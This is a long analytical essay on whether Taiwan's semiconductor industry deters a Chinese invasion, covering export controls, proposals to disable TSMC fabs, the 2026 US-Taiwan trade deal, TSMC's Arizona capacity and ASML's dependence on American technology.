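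How strongly Taiwan's chip industry deters an invasion depends on how much Beijing values unification, which outsiders can only guess. Every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, argues that Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it sees no other way to achieve it. USIP's *Costly Conflict* says it is unclear how much loss Xi Jinping would accept. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, doubts that Beijing fears this "silicon shield" at all and thinks chips are unlikely to be a primary factor for or against an invasion.

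However, Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) describes China's leaders as increasingly assertive but not gamblers, and as anxious about how other countries see them, especially in the Global South. If so, Addison's older version of the argument may be more plausible than the newer one, because the damage to other countries would restrain Beijing.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, argues that China's desire for Taiwan does not explain when China would act on it. This is a reply to the common objection that chips cannot matter because the Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before anyone made semiconductors there. China has wanted the island for 75 years and has not invaded, because the costs have outweighed the benefits, and chips have been among those costs and benefits for the last 25 years. The argument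 seems right, but it shows only that chips can have some weight in China's decision.

American policy has been weakening this deterrent. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It also expanded its use of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American tools, software or designs. TSMC therefore cannot freely make the best AI chips for Chinese customers. McKinney points out that China has less to lose in a war if it already does without such chips in peacetime.

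China would still lose a lot. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor make phones with Qualcomm and MediaTek processors, most of which TSMC makes. Washington has also relaxed some of its restrictions. It moved sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI accelerator, to case-by-case review in January 2026 and later cleared them for about ten Chinese companies (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). But Huawei, the firm at the centre of China's AI hardware effort, has a largely domestic supply chain that would give it some protection.

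For AI in particular, Taiwan's chip industry may even encourage an invasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would harm the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because the West relies on new chips from Taiwan, and that it could give China a decisive advantage. A government that cared mainly about its relative position in AI might then see the loss of Taiwan's factories as a reason to attack. But the advantage would take time to appear, because the machines already installed would keep working. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%, according to figures that Pham and Scholten cite. Even if the United States received no new chips, China would have to increase its own stock roughly fivefold to catch up.

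### Why captured factories would soon stop

Another worry is that China might invade to take the factories. In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, warned that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind. Some Chinese commentators have also linked taking Taiwan to gaining its chip industry. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, an economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC, as evidence that influential Chinese people think this way. Her remark is less alarming in context because, as Defense Priorities points out, she was discussing what China should do if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Neither she nor the columnists who have made similar arguments decide whether China goes to war.

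An invader would find it hard to use Taiwan's chip factories. The factories would first have to survive the fighting, and many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centres. They would then need steady electricity and water, which cyberattacks or bombing could interrupt, and their engineers, some of whom would flee or refuse to work.

After that, supplies would run down. A chip factory continually uses up chemicals such as photoresist, many of them made in Japan. Its machines need spare parts and regular servicing by the companies that built them. ASML's most complex machines contain more than 100,000 components, often with only one supplier for a given component. The light sources come from TRUMPF and the optics from Zeiss, both German firms. Design software comes mostly from American firms, and without it the factories could keep making old chips but would struggle to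 take on new designs. Pottinger expects Washington and its allies to cut off all this support, as they cut off much of their trade with Russia in 2022.

A foundry also depends on its customers. Apple and Nvidia trust TSMC to keep their most valuable designs secret, and they would be unlikely to send those designs to a factory under Chinese occupation. China could fill some of the capacity with orders from its own chip designers, but it would lose the business that made TSMC valuable.

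How long the factories would stay idle is less certain. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution. They have already surprised many observers with what they can do on older DUV machines. Taiwan's older production lines would probably be the easiest to restart, since Chinese chipmakers already run many similar machines. The most advanced lines need EUV machines, which China has not been able to buy, and even a broken one might help the engineers trying to build a Chinese version. Captured factories would therefore be nearly worthless at first but might have some value ten years later.

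### Proposals to destroy or disable the machines

McKinney and his co-author Peter Harris wanted to remove that long-run value. In their 2021 article *Broken Nest*, they proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. One of their inspirations was a Chinese science-fiction series in which Earth deters an alien invasion by threatening to expose both worlds to destruction.

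The reaction was hostile almost everywhere. China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page refutation. A story spread in Taiwan that the United States planned to blow up TSMC, usually with no mention that this would happen only if China invaded. McKinney attributes much of this to sources linked to Beijing. Taiwan's defence minister said Taiwan would not allow the United States to blow up TSMC. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defence, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year. Others called the plan unnecessary because China could not run the factories without foreign support.

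McKinney answers Flournoy that an invasion would already have done most of that damage, and that her objection makes sense only if the United States intended to go on buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan. He answers the others that telling China the factories would be useless amounts to an invitation to try, if there is any chance that Chinese engineers could revive them. Both answers are reasonable, but together they limit what the plan can do. If captured factories would never work again, destroying them adds nothing. If they would work again after some years, destroying them takes away a distant and uncertain reward. To put this in the earlier formula, let G be the value of working factories to China and r the chance of getting them to work. Beijing then attacks if

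pV + rG − K − L > 0

and demolition reduces r to zero. It hardly changes L, since the war would stop the chips in any case.

The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip industry is also hard to believe. By the time Chinese troops land, the threat will have failed to deter them, and carrying it out would ruin an industry that Taiwan's people would depend on after the war. Taiwanese leaders make the threat even less credible when they denounce the idea in peacetime.

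Remote disabling avoids some of the problems with demolition. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could remotely shut down its EUV machines in Taiwan. McKinney adds that the Dutch government has practised using this ability, and that Taiwan's technology minister implied soon afterwards that the order could be sent over the internet. He considers remote disabling more credible than demolition because ASML and the Dutch government could give the order and would not be under occupation.

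There is no public information on how the mechanism works or how permanent its effects would be. Skilled engineers might unlock a machine that software has locked, or take it apart to study. The reports also concern only EUV machines, not the older equipment that makes most of the world's chips. The signal might not arrive either, because before invading, China could cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. Chinese ships have already severed the two cables that serve Taiwan's Matsu islands, supposedly by accident. McKinney recommends a satellite network as a backup, and warns that the one Taiwan has been acquiring is easier to jam than Starlink. He describes the gain in deterrence from all this as marginal and hard to measure.

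### The network behind TSMC

Pham and Scholten, two political scientists, build a broader theory on the captured-factory problem. They argue that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its presence would encourage an invasion, because China could seize the factories and move straight to the technological frontier. Conquerors in the past could benefit from seizing oil or farmland. Japan, for example, could capture Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War and use the oil. But the chip industry is spread over many countries, so no army can capture all of it. Pham and Scholten compare this network to the Roman testudo, a formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

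The essay draws on Pham and Scholten's journal article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which covers all international crises and whether they escalated. The essay adds a case study of the chip supply chain. Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, published by IGCC, explains that most earlier studies used totals for trade in finished goods. Pham and Scholten isolate trade in the parts and materials that pass through complex supply chains, and conclude that this trade promotes peace on the whole.

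Their method is qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher records which conditions were present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome, such as a crisis that did not escalate. Two ratios measure the fit:

consistency = cases with both the combination and the outcome ÷ all cases with the combination

coverage = cases with both ÷ all cases with the outcome

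Neither ratio measures how much additional supply-chain trade would lower the risk of war, so a government can't use the method to estimate how much deterrence that trade would provide. Countries that share complex supply chains also tend to be rich, and many of them are allies, so it is hard to know what kept them at peace. Few past crises probably involved a supply chain as concentrated as the one for leading-edge chips, or a goal as important to one side as Taiwan is to China. The study makes the theory more plausible in general but is weak evidence about Taiwan.

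The theory that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion explains well why invading for the chips would be foolish, but less well why China would not invade for other reasons. A government that wants the island itself could accept the ruin of its factories. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could also respond to an invasion by no longer supplying China's own chipmakers, but they would have to choose to do so, and China could retaliate by withholding minerals.

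Pham and Scholten also conclude, as does McKinney, that the United States is weakening its own deterrent with export controls. The controls push China to replace foreign inputs, which leaves it with less to fear from being cut off. Pottinger instead recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and its components, so that China stays dependent on imported chips for longer. He would allow exports of most finished chips, except those for uses such as missiles and supercomputers.

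The two camps disagree mainly about chipmaking machines, and less about finished chips. China cannot lose in a war the chips it is already barred from buying in peacetime, so banning sales clearly reduces L. The effect of withholding machines is less clear. Pottinger concedes that controls usually delay a rival rather than stop it, and Pham and Scholten cite assessments that a working Chinese EUV machine will not arrive before 2030. Withholding equipment could therefore increase China's dependence until it can build its own machines, and reduce it afterwards. Which effect matters more depends on when an attack is most likely, and Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their case assumes a risk spread over a long period. Someone who expected a war by 2030 would have good reason to side with Pottinger.

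### Whether the United States would fight for the chips

Addison's second claim starts from an undisputed dependence on Taiwan's chips. TSMC's ten largest customers had a combined market value of $14 trillion in February 2026. But this dependence is a weak reason to go to war, because fighting would probably wreck or idle the factories, whereas Kuwait's oil was still in the ground when the Gulf War ended. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the United States would lose about twice as much output in a war with China as in a blockade of Taiwan that it did not fight over. Defense Priorities argues more broadly that a war between great powers would do far more damage than losing the chips.

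A blockade gives Washington a better reason to act than an invasion does. The factories might survive a blockade and could begin recovering once ships could move again, though idle factories might need months to resume exports. Chips are therefore a good reason to deter an invasion or break a blockade, but a poor reason to join a war that has already reached the factories. If Beijing understands this, it may doubt the American threat to intervene against an invasion, which is the case that worries Taiwan most.

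The United States has reasons besides chips to defend Taiwan. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth, partly because Washington has wanted to keep the Communist Party out of Taiwan since 1945. That date is too early, since President Truman ruled out military help for the island's forces in January 1950 and changed course only when the Korean War began that June. But American protection still predates the chip industry by decades, so chips can't be its foundation, though they may still add to it today.

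The American commitment to defend Taiwan has, if anything, weakened as AI has made the island's chip factories more valuable, which suggests that the factories add little protection. George W. Bush said in 2001 that the US military would protect Taiwan, and President Biden said much the same in 2022. Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence, and has since returned to the older policy of not saying what the United States would do. Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean* contrasts two appearances by his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who at the first promised to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later he did not mention Taiwan on stage, and when asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale he said that it was the president's decision. The president's outlook appears to matter more than the supply of chips.

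Relying on Taiwan for chips also gives Washington a reason to end that reliance. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) describes how the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, which was supposed to protect the island, has come to look to its customers like a single point of failure. Pham and Scholten worry that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips at home.

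Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears instead that the shield might work. He argues that TSMC's investment in American plants, worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, may come to look like a large bribe that gives the United States an economic interest in protecting Taiwan. In his view, guarding TSMC's factories cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China that cares far more about the island. Goldstein's warning and Addison's promise both assume that chips would bring the United States into a war, so people who doubt this have less reason to believe either.

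Defense Priorities thinks the belief that chips protect Taiwan has probably contributed to the island's low defence spending. Other causes are at least as visible, including an opposition-controlled legislature that has resisted larger military budgets and voters who prefer social spending. But if chips protect Taiwan less than its people think, this belief may have left the island underarmed.

### What the long peace can show

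China has not invaded Taiwan in the 26 years since Addison's article appeared. That is weaker evidence for the shield than it might seem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any year is 1% if the shield works and 2% if it doesn't. The chance of 26 years without an attack is then

0.99²⁶ ≈ 77% with the shield, and 0.98²⁶ ≈ 59% without it

Peace was likely whether or not Taiwan's chip industry deters invasion, so the peace so far is only weak evidence that it does. Someone who started at 50% should now put the probability of a deterrent effect at about 57%.

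Even that is generous, because it counts years in which China may not have been able to invade. As late as 2003 the Pentagon judged that Taiwan's air force and navy were better in quality than China's. Years in which China could not invade provide no evidence about what would deter it. In more recent years China has also faced the possibility of American intervention, the threat of sanctions and doubts about its own untested army, so the absence of war does not show which of these factors deterred an invasion.

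The absence of an attack is somewhat better evidence against the idea that the factories strongly tempt China to invade. If they had raised the yearly chance of an attack to 10%, the probability of 26 years without one would have been only about 6%. If only the last ten years count, the probability is 35%, so the evidence is much weaker.

China has kept pressuring Taiwan by means short of war. A Bloomberg Economics index based on Chinese military activity and official rhetoric peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. It has risen again since Lai took office in 2024. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a further rise in tension would cost China 0.6% of its output. Taiwan's chip factories keep running under this kind of pressure, so the fear of losing them does little to discourage it.

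## Taiwan's leverage over the United States and the move of chipmaking to Arizona

Taiwan's government would have to threaten to withhold chips to use them as leverage in peacetime, and it has never publicly made that threat against the United States. American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and the United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and the only country likely to fight for it. Taiwan has openly made such a threat against South Africa, a much weaker country.

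### The curbs on South Africa

South Africa broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1998 but let it keep a representative office in Pretoria, the administrative capital. In October 2024 it told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in July 2025 it reclassified the office as a purely commercial one. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need government approval to ship 47 products, including chips, to South Africa. The rule was to take effect after 60 days, but Taiwan suspended it two days after the announcement, saying that South Africa had asked for talks.

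Taiwan never stopped a shipment, so the case shows only the effect of a threat. The threat brought South Africa into talks within two days, but South Africa had not restored the office's location or status when Taiwan backed down. South Africa also had some leverage of its own, as a major source of the platinum-group metals that chipmakers use. Giving in would also have annoyed China, its largest trading partner, and that probably mattered more to South Africa than a delay in chip deliveries.

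Taiwan's position is far worse against the United States. The loss from a cutoff would be enormous, but Washington has little reason to believe Taipei would order one. Washington could respond by withholding weapons or cutting TSMC off from the American tools and design software it needs.

### Tariffs and the 2026 agreement

The open threats have come from Washington. President Trump set a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods in April 2025 and later lowered it to 20%, according to LexisNexis' *U.S., Taiwan sign $250 billion trade deal, cutting tariffs on Taiwanese goods* (2026). In September 2025, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he had proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips that Americans need. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had never agreed to an even split and would not.

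The two sides reached a deal in January 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* gives the main terms:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment.
- The general tariff on Taiwanese goods will not exceed 15%.
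- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States can import a quota of chips free of any future chip tariff.

The $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025 (Kapoor, 2026, *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*). Lutnick said that Taiwan would probably have faced a 100% tariff if it had refused to manufacture in America. He added that the Taiwanese needed to "keep our president happy" because the president was the key to protecting their country. The summary of the deal contains no military commitment in return.

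The quota rewards a particular amount of American capacity. A company that plans new US capacity of u wafers can import 2.5u duty-free while it builds, and 1.5u once the plant is finished. If its American customers need D wafers in total, it avoids the tariff entirely when

2.5u ≥ D during construction, and u + 1.5u ≥ D afterwards

Both conditions give u ≥ 0.4D, so the company must build enough to cover 40% of its American sales. Lutnick's stated goal was also 40%, but he was talking about moving that share of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain.

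So far the tariff has been mild. In January 2026 Trump used Section 232, a law that permits tariffs on national-security grounds, to put a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips, but the order exempted chips for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 almost untouched by the duty. At the full 25%, importers would have owed about $36 billion, and much of that cost would have fallen on the American companies building AI data centres. This is the best evidence that Taiwan's position restrains Washington. Taipei didn't have to threaten anything, because the duty would have hurt the American AI industry.

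The exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that a review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, and that the US government had not published it by late August. Taiwan has tried to delay any wider chip tariff. Cheng said in June that she wanted the quotas and exemptions settled first, and said of the tariff itself, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

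### Concessions that did not end the demands

In February the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis of the general tariffs, but the chip quotas survived because they rested on a different law. Washington then opened two investigations under Section 301, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. ETTV America's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026) reports that these led to a 10% tariff in July on Taiwan's traditional exports and a proposal in November to bring the rate back to 15%. Under the proposal, the rate would rise to 25% on all Taiwanese goods if Washington is dissatisfied with how Taiwan keeps its promises. Taipei says it is confident the 15% will hold. The hearing begins on 25 January 2027.

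Requests for investment also continued. In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion, bringing its American commitment to $265 billion and 12 facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for the increase. In September Lutnick expected a further $20 billion to $30 billion from Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). He also warned that tariffs were coming for companies that don't make chips in America. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, said he didn't think companies had a choice about building abroad.

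Schelling's point about assurance applies here because Taiwan is providing factories, which are very hard to take back, in exchange for tariff promises that Washington can reopen. The deal still has some value for Taipei because it includes a written promise of favourable treatment for chips and electronics, which make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

Not all of the $265 billion was a concession, because American pressure probably influenced where TSMC built more than how much it built. TSMC made its first commitment, of $12 billion, in 2020, long before these tariffs. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the latest increase to strong demand from American customers over several years, and a company with more orders than it can fill would have built new factories somewhere.

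### What Taiwan keeps at home

Taiwan has refused to let TSMC move its newest chipmaking processes abroad. TSMC calls its recent processes, from older to newer, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. Taiwanese law lets the government block foreign investments that would endanger national security, and officials said in late 2025 that plants abroad must stay two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan, which they call the N-2 rule. After the July announcement, the Cabinet again promised to keep the most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

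So far the rule has had little effect on the United States, because construction takes so long that Arizona would be behind anyway. TSMC started N3 production in Taiwan around the end of 2022 and plans to start it in Arizona in the second half of 2027, nearly five years later. It started N2 production in Taiwan in late 2025 and aims to start it in Arizona by the end of the decade. A new process arrives every two or three years, so the construction delay alone puts Arizona almost two generations behind.

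A14 could be the first real test of the rule. TSMC plans to begin making it in Taiwan in 2028 and also lists it for Phoenix, but without a date. The chip designer AMD has said it will use A14 there. If American customers ask for A14 in Phoenix soon after 2028, Taipei will have to enforce the rule against the United States, its protector, or reinterpret it. Taipei has some room to reinterpret, because whether the rule allows A14 in Phoenix depends on whether A16 counts as a separate generation.

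### What Arizona produces

The table's dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The processes for the fourth and fifth fabs (chip factories) come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

| Plant | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
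| First fab | N4 | running | since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | building finished in 2025, machines due from late 2026 | second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | machines due from September 2027 | by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | site preparation by July 2026 | no date |
| Fifth fab | newer than A16 | groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | no date |
| First packaging plant | advanced packaging | early construction in 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

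At the December groundbreaking Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it remained $265 billion.

Published figures for Arizona's output differ by a factor of ten. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* says the first fab started at about 10,000 wafers a month and was heading for 30,000. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) gives 90,000 to 100,000. The higher figure is almost certainly wrong for a single fab, because Tom's Hardware reports a goal of at least 100,000 for the entire cluster. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two fabs would together make about 50,000 a month. An estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 today seems reasonable.

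Arizona's 25,000 or so wafers a month would be about 6% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity. Arizona has no capacity in the two newest families, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre (N2). The 6% estimate assumes that TSMC can make about 150,000 wafers a month in its 5-nanometre family, which includes N4, another 150,000 in its 3-nanometre family, and about 90,000 in N2 at the end of 2026. The N2 figure comes from Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, which calls it soft.

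The share will rise slowly. In January, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expected the United States to have 15% of the two countries' combined capacity by 2030 and 20% by 2036, with Taiwan holding the rest. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says that Arizona will hold about 30% of capacity for N2 and newer processes once TSMC has built everything it has announced. TSMC gave the same figure before it added four fabs to the plan. If both figures were up to date when given, TSMC's expansion in Taiwan has offset the effect of the extra $100 billion on Arizona's share.

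The extra cost of making chips in Arizona is not the main obstacle to moving production there. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has said that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more. If making the processor accounts for a tenth of an AI accelerator's price, even a 20% premium adds only 2% to that price. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, according to a transcript of its earnings call on AllMind. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, so it can easily afford the loss. The city of Phoenix reports that the share of usable chips in Arizona is comparable to that in Taiwan.

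Packaging is a much bigger problem. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025, but such wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging before their chips can go into servers. Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year* reports that TSMC planned to raise its capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method most accelerators use, from 75,000–80,000 wafers a month to 120,000–130,000 during 2026. None of this capacity is in Arizona. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*, dates the first packaging plant there to 2029 at the latest, while Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2028.

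### Intel and Samsung

Intel makes chips on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona. Borecraft cites a belief that the line will peak at around 40,000 wafers a month, more than TSMC's first Arizona fab makes. Intel uses much of that capacity for its own processors. It also packages chips in New Mexico, which makes it the only company close to offering both chipmaking and packaging in the United States. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw the plan for such a stake as a sign that Washington didn't want to rely on TSMC alone.

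Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea and has been building a plant in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla.

Intel and Samsung cannot replace TSMC quickly. Engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the physical design and testing it again, which usually takes more than a year. The two companies can therefore do much more to relieve a shortage that is years away than one that is imminent.

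### How much demand the United States could meet without Taiwan

Three quantities give a rough estimate of how much of the American demand for AI chips TSMC's American fabs can meet. Let A be the share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity that is in the United States, a the share of TSMC's total leading-edge capacity that goes into AI chips, and d the American share of demand for AI chips. If the American fabs use the same share of their capacity for AI chips as TSMC does overall, they meet A ÷ d of American demand. If the government or the market shifts all of their capacity to AI chips, they meet A ÷ (a × d).

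The estimate uses two values for A, the 6% above and Kung's 15% for 2030. It uses 75% for d, which is close to the American share of installed high-end computing power. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to VectorShift, and TrendForce reports that advanced processes made up 74% of revenue in the third quarter of that year. Dividing the first share by the second gives about 25% for a. TSMC expects AI revenue to grow by more than 50% a year until 2029 and total revenue by about 25%, so a would be around 50% by 2030.

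| | Now | Around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of capacity (A) | 6% | 15% |
| Share of capacity used for AI chips (a) | 25% | 50% |
| American share of AI-chip demand (d) | 75% | 75% |
| Demand met with the usual mix of products | 8% | 20% |
| Demand met if the fabs make only AI chips | 32% | 40% |

These figures cover only the processor wafers. TSMC does 90% of the world's advanced packaging. If all of the other 10% could handle AI accelerators and served only American buyers, it would meet 13% of their demand. Some of that 10% is also in Taiwan, and little of the rest could switch immediately. The United States could therefore get very few finished AI chips without Taiwan today, probably less than a tenth of what it buys and close to none in the first months.

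The 2030 estimate of 20% to 40% assumes that the new packaging plants open on time and are large enough, but TSMC has not announced their capacity. If A reaches only 10%, the range falls to 13% to 27%. If Intel and Samsung make AI chips on wafers equal to another 5% of TSMC's capacity, the range rises by 13 percentage points. A share between a quarter and a third looks most likely, which would still leave the United States dependent on Taiwan for most of its AI chips.

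Under the same assumptions, current American demand is roughly 73,000 wafers a month. A finished Arizona cluster making 100,000 a month could cover all of that if it made nothing else and had enough packaging capacity. The United States could then keep adding computing power at the 2026 rate, though not at the rate its companies will want by then.

### Whether American plants make Taiwan less safe

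Many Taiwanese fear that moving production to America will weaken the silicon shield. In 2025 Eric Chu, then leader of the opposition Kuomintang, made this objection to the even split. Lutnick argued the opposite, asking how the United States would get the chips it needed to protect the island if Taiwan made 95% of them. The tariff negotiations support a different concern, raised by the Lowy Institute, that Taiwan's dominance causes friction with Trump and that Washington can turn it into leverage against Taiwan.

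How new chip plants in Arizona would affect an American decision to fight for Taiwan depends on whether China invades or blockades the island. Saving the chip supply is already a poor reason to resist an invasion, so the plants would barely change the case for intervening. They would also make a long war easier to sustain, so Lutnick's argument is strongest for an invasion. Saving the supply is a better reason to break a blockade, and the plants would weaken that reason, so Chu's objection is strongest for a blockade.

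The Arizona fabs also depend on Taiwan because TSMC develops its new processes there. If a war scattered the company's engineers, the American fabs would keep running but would get no new processes. Washington will therefore still have a reason to protect Taiwan after the Arizona fabs are finished, though a weaker one than it has today, when almost every AI accelerator that an American company buys has passed through Taiwan.

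On the official timetable, chipmaking will move gradually, and four-fifths of the capacity will still be in Taiwan in 2036. Taipei therefore has time to bargain for something firmer than tariff rates, such as arms deliveries. But it would have to ask before the new packaging plants open, because packaging is the step the United States is currently least able to replace, and the plants will end that dependence.

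## The Netherlands, ASML and American pressure

In both Taiwan and Arizona, TSMC prints the finest layers of its chips with machines from ASML, a company based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. Moving chipmaking to America does not reduce this dependence, so in principle the Netherlands has more lasting leverage over the AI leader than Taiwan does. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited this dependence in November 2022, when Washington wanted ASML to stop selling certain machines to China. She said that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too." Less than two years later, the Netherlands had adopted the restrictions Washington wanted.

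### How an EUV machine works

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure has a width of about

width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and cannot fall below 0.25. With k at 0.3, a DUV immersion machine (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) prints lines about 43 nanometres wide, and a standard EUV machine (λ = 13.5 nanometres, NA = 0.33) prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

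Chipmakers can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by splitting one layer into several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and must line up with the previous one to within a nanometre or two. Dylan puts the practical limit of DUV immersion at the 7-nanometre generation of chips and says EUV machines can print the 5-nanometre generation and later ones.

An EUV machine makes and uses its light in four steps:

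1. A nozzle releases droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 of them a second.
2. A laser strikes each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second heats it to about 220,000°C, which makes the tin give off EUV light.
3. Mirrors collect the light and direct it onto the mask, which reflects the circuit pattern. Lenses would not work, because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum.
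4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer.

Each mirror has many layers, all nanometres thick, and still absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, only about 3% of the light (0.7¹⁰) is left. The light source therefore has to be extremely powerful and the mirrors almost perfect.

### Why only ASML makes them

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and the equipment maker ASM International. Government subsidies paid for about half of its research in its early years. But its monopoly on EUV owes much to decisions in the United States. In 1996 Congress cut funding for EUV research at the Department of Energy, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML started its own programme with Zeiss in 1998, and the two efforts merged a year later.

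Intel supported the merger because it wanted more companies able to supply the machines. Tensions between the United States and Japan ruled out Nikon and Canon, then ASML's main competitors. ASML received a licence to use the American technology. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. That left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

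Developing EUV cost tens of billions of dollars, and much of what ASML learned is hard to write down. Its engineers work beside the machines in customers' fabs and learn some repairs, such as rewiring the area around the tin nozzle, only by doing them.

ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands but cannot make them from Dutch inputs alone:

| What ASML needs | Source | Country |
|---|---|---|
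| EUV light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego | United States |
| Lasers that heat the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
| Mirrors | Zeiss, the only maker | Germany |
| Electron-beam tools that find defects | HMI, an ASML subsidiary in San Jose | United States |
| Right to make EUV machines | licence from the Department of Energy | United States |
| Research | former Silicon Valley Group site in Connecticut | United States |
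| Chips inside the machines | American designs and design software | mainly United States |

ASML owns Cymer and HMI, but this gives the Dutch government little protection from American pressure because both companies operate in California under American law. If the US government stopped Cymer from shipping light sources, ASML could not finish an EUV machine for any customer. Germany could also halt production by withholding mirrors or lasers, although it has no evident reason to.

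### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law can cover a product made abroad because of what is in it or because of how somebody made it. The de minimis rule concerns the contents. It compares

American share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished product

with a threshold, which is normally 25% for goods going to China. Suppose a €60 million machine contains controlled American parts worth €6 million. The share is 10%, so the machine falls outside American control. If the threshold is zero, a single controlled part is enough to bring it in.

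The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign product made directly from American technology or software, or by a plant or major piece of equipment that was itself made that way, even if the product contains no American parts. A company can escape the de minimis rule by replacing its American parts, but to escape the direct product rule it would also have to replace the American software and tools used in production.

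The US government can fine a company that disobeys, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. All three penalties would hurt ASML because it has subsidiaries, staff and suppliers in the United States.

### The controls from 2019 to 2024

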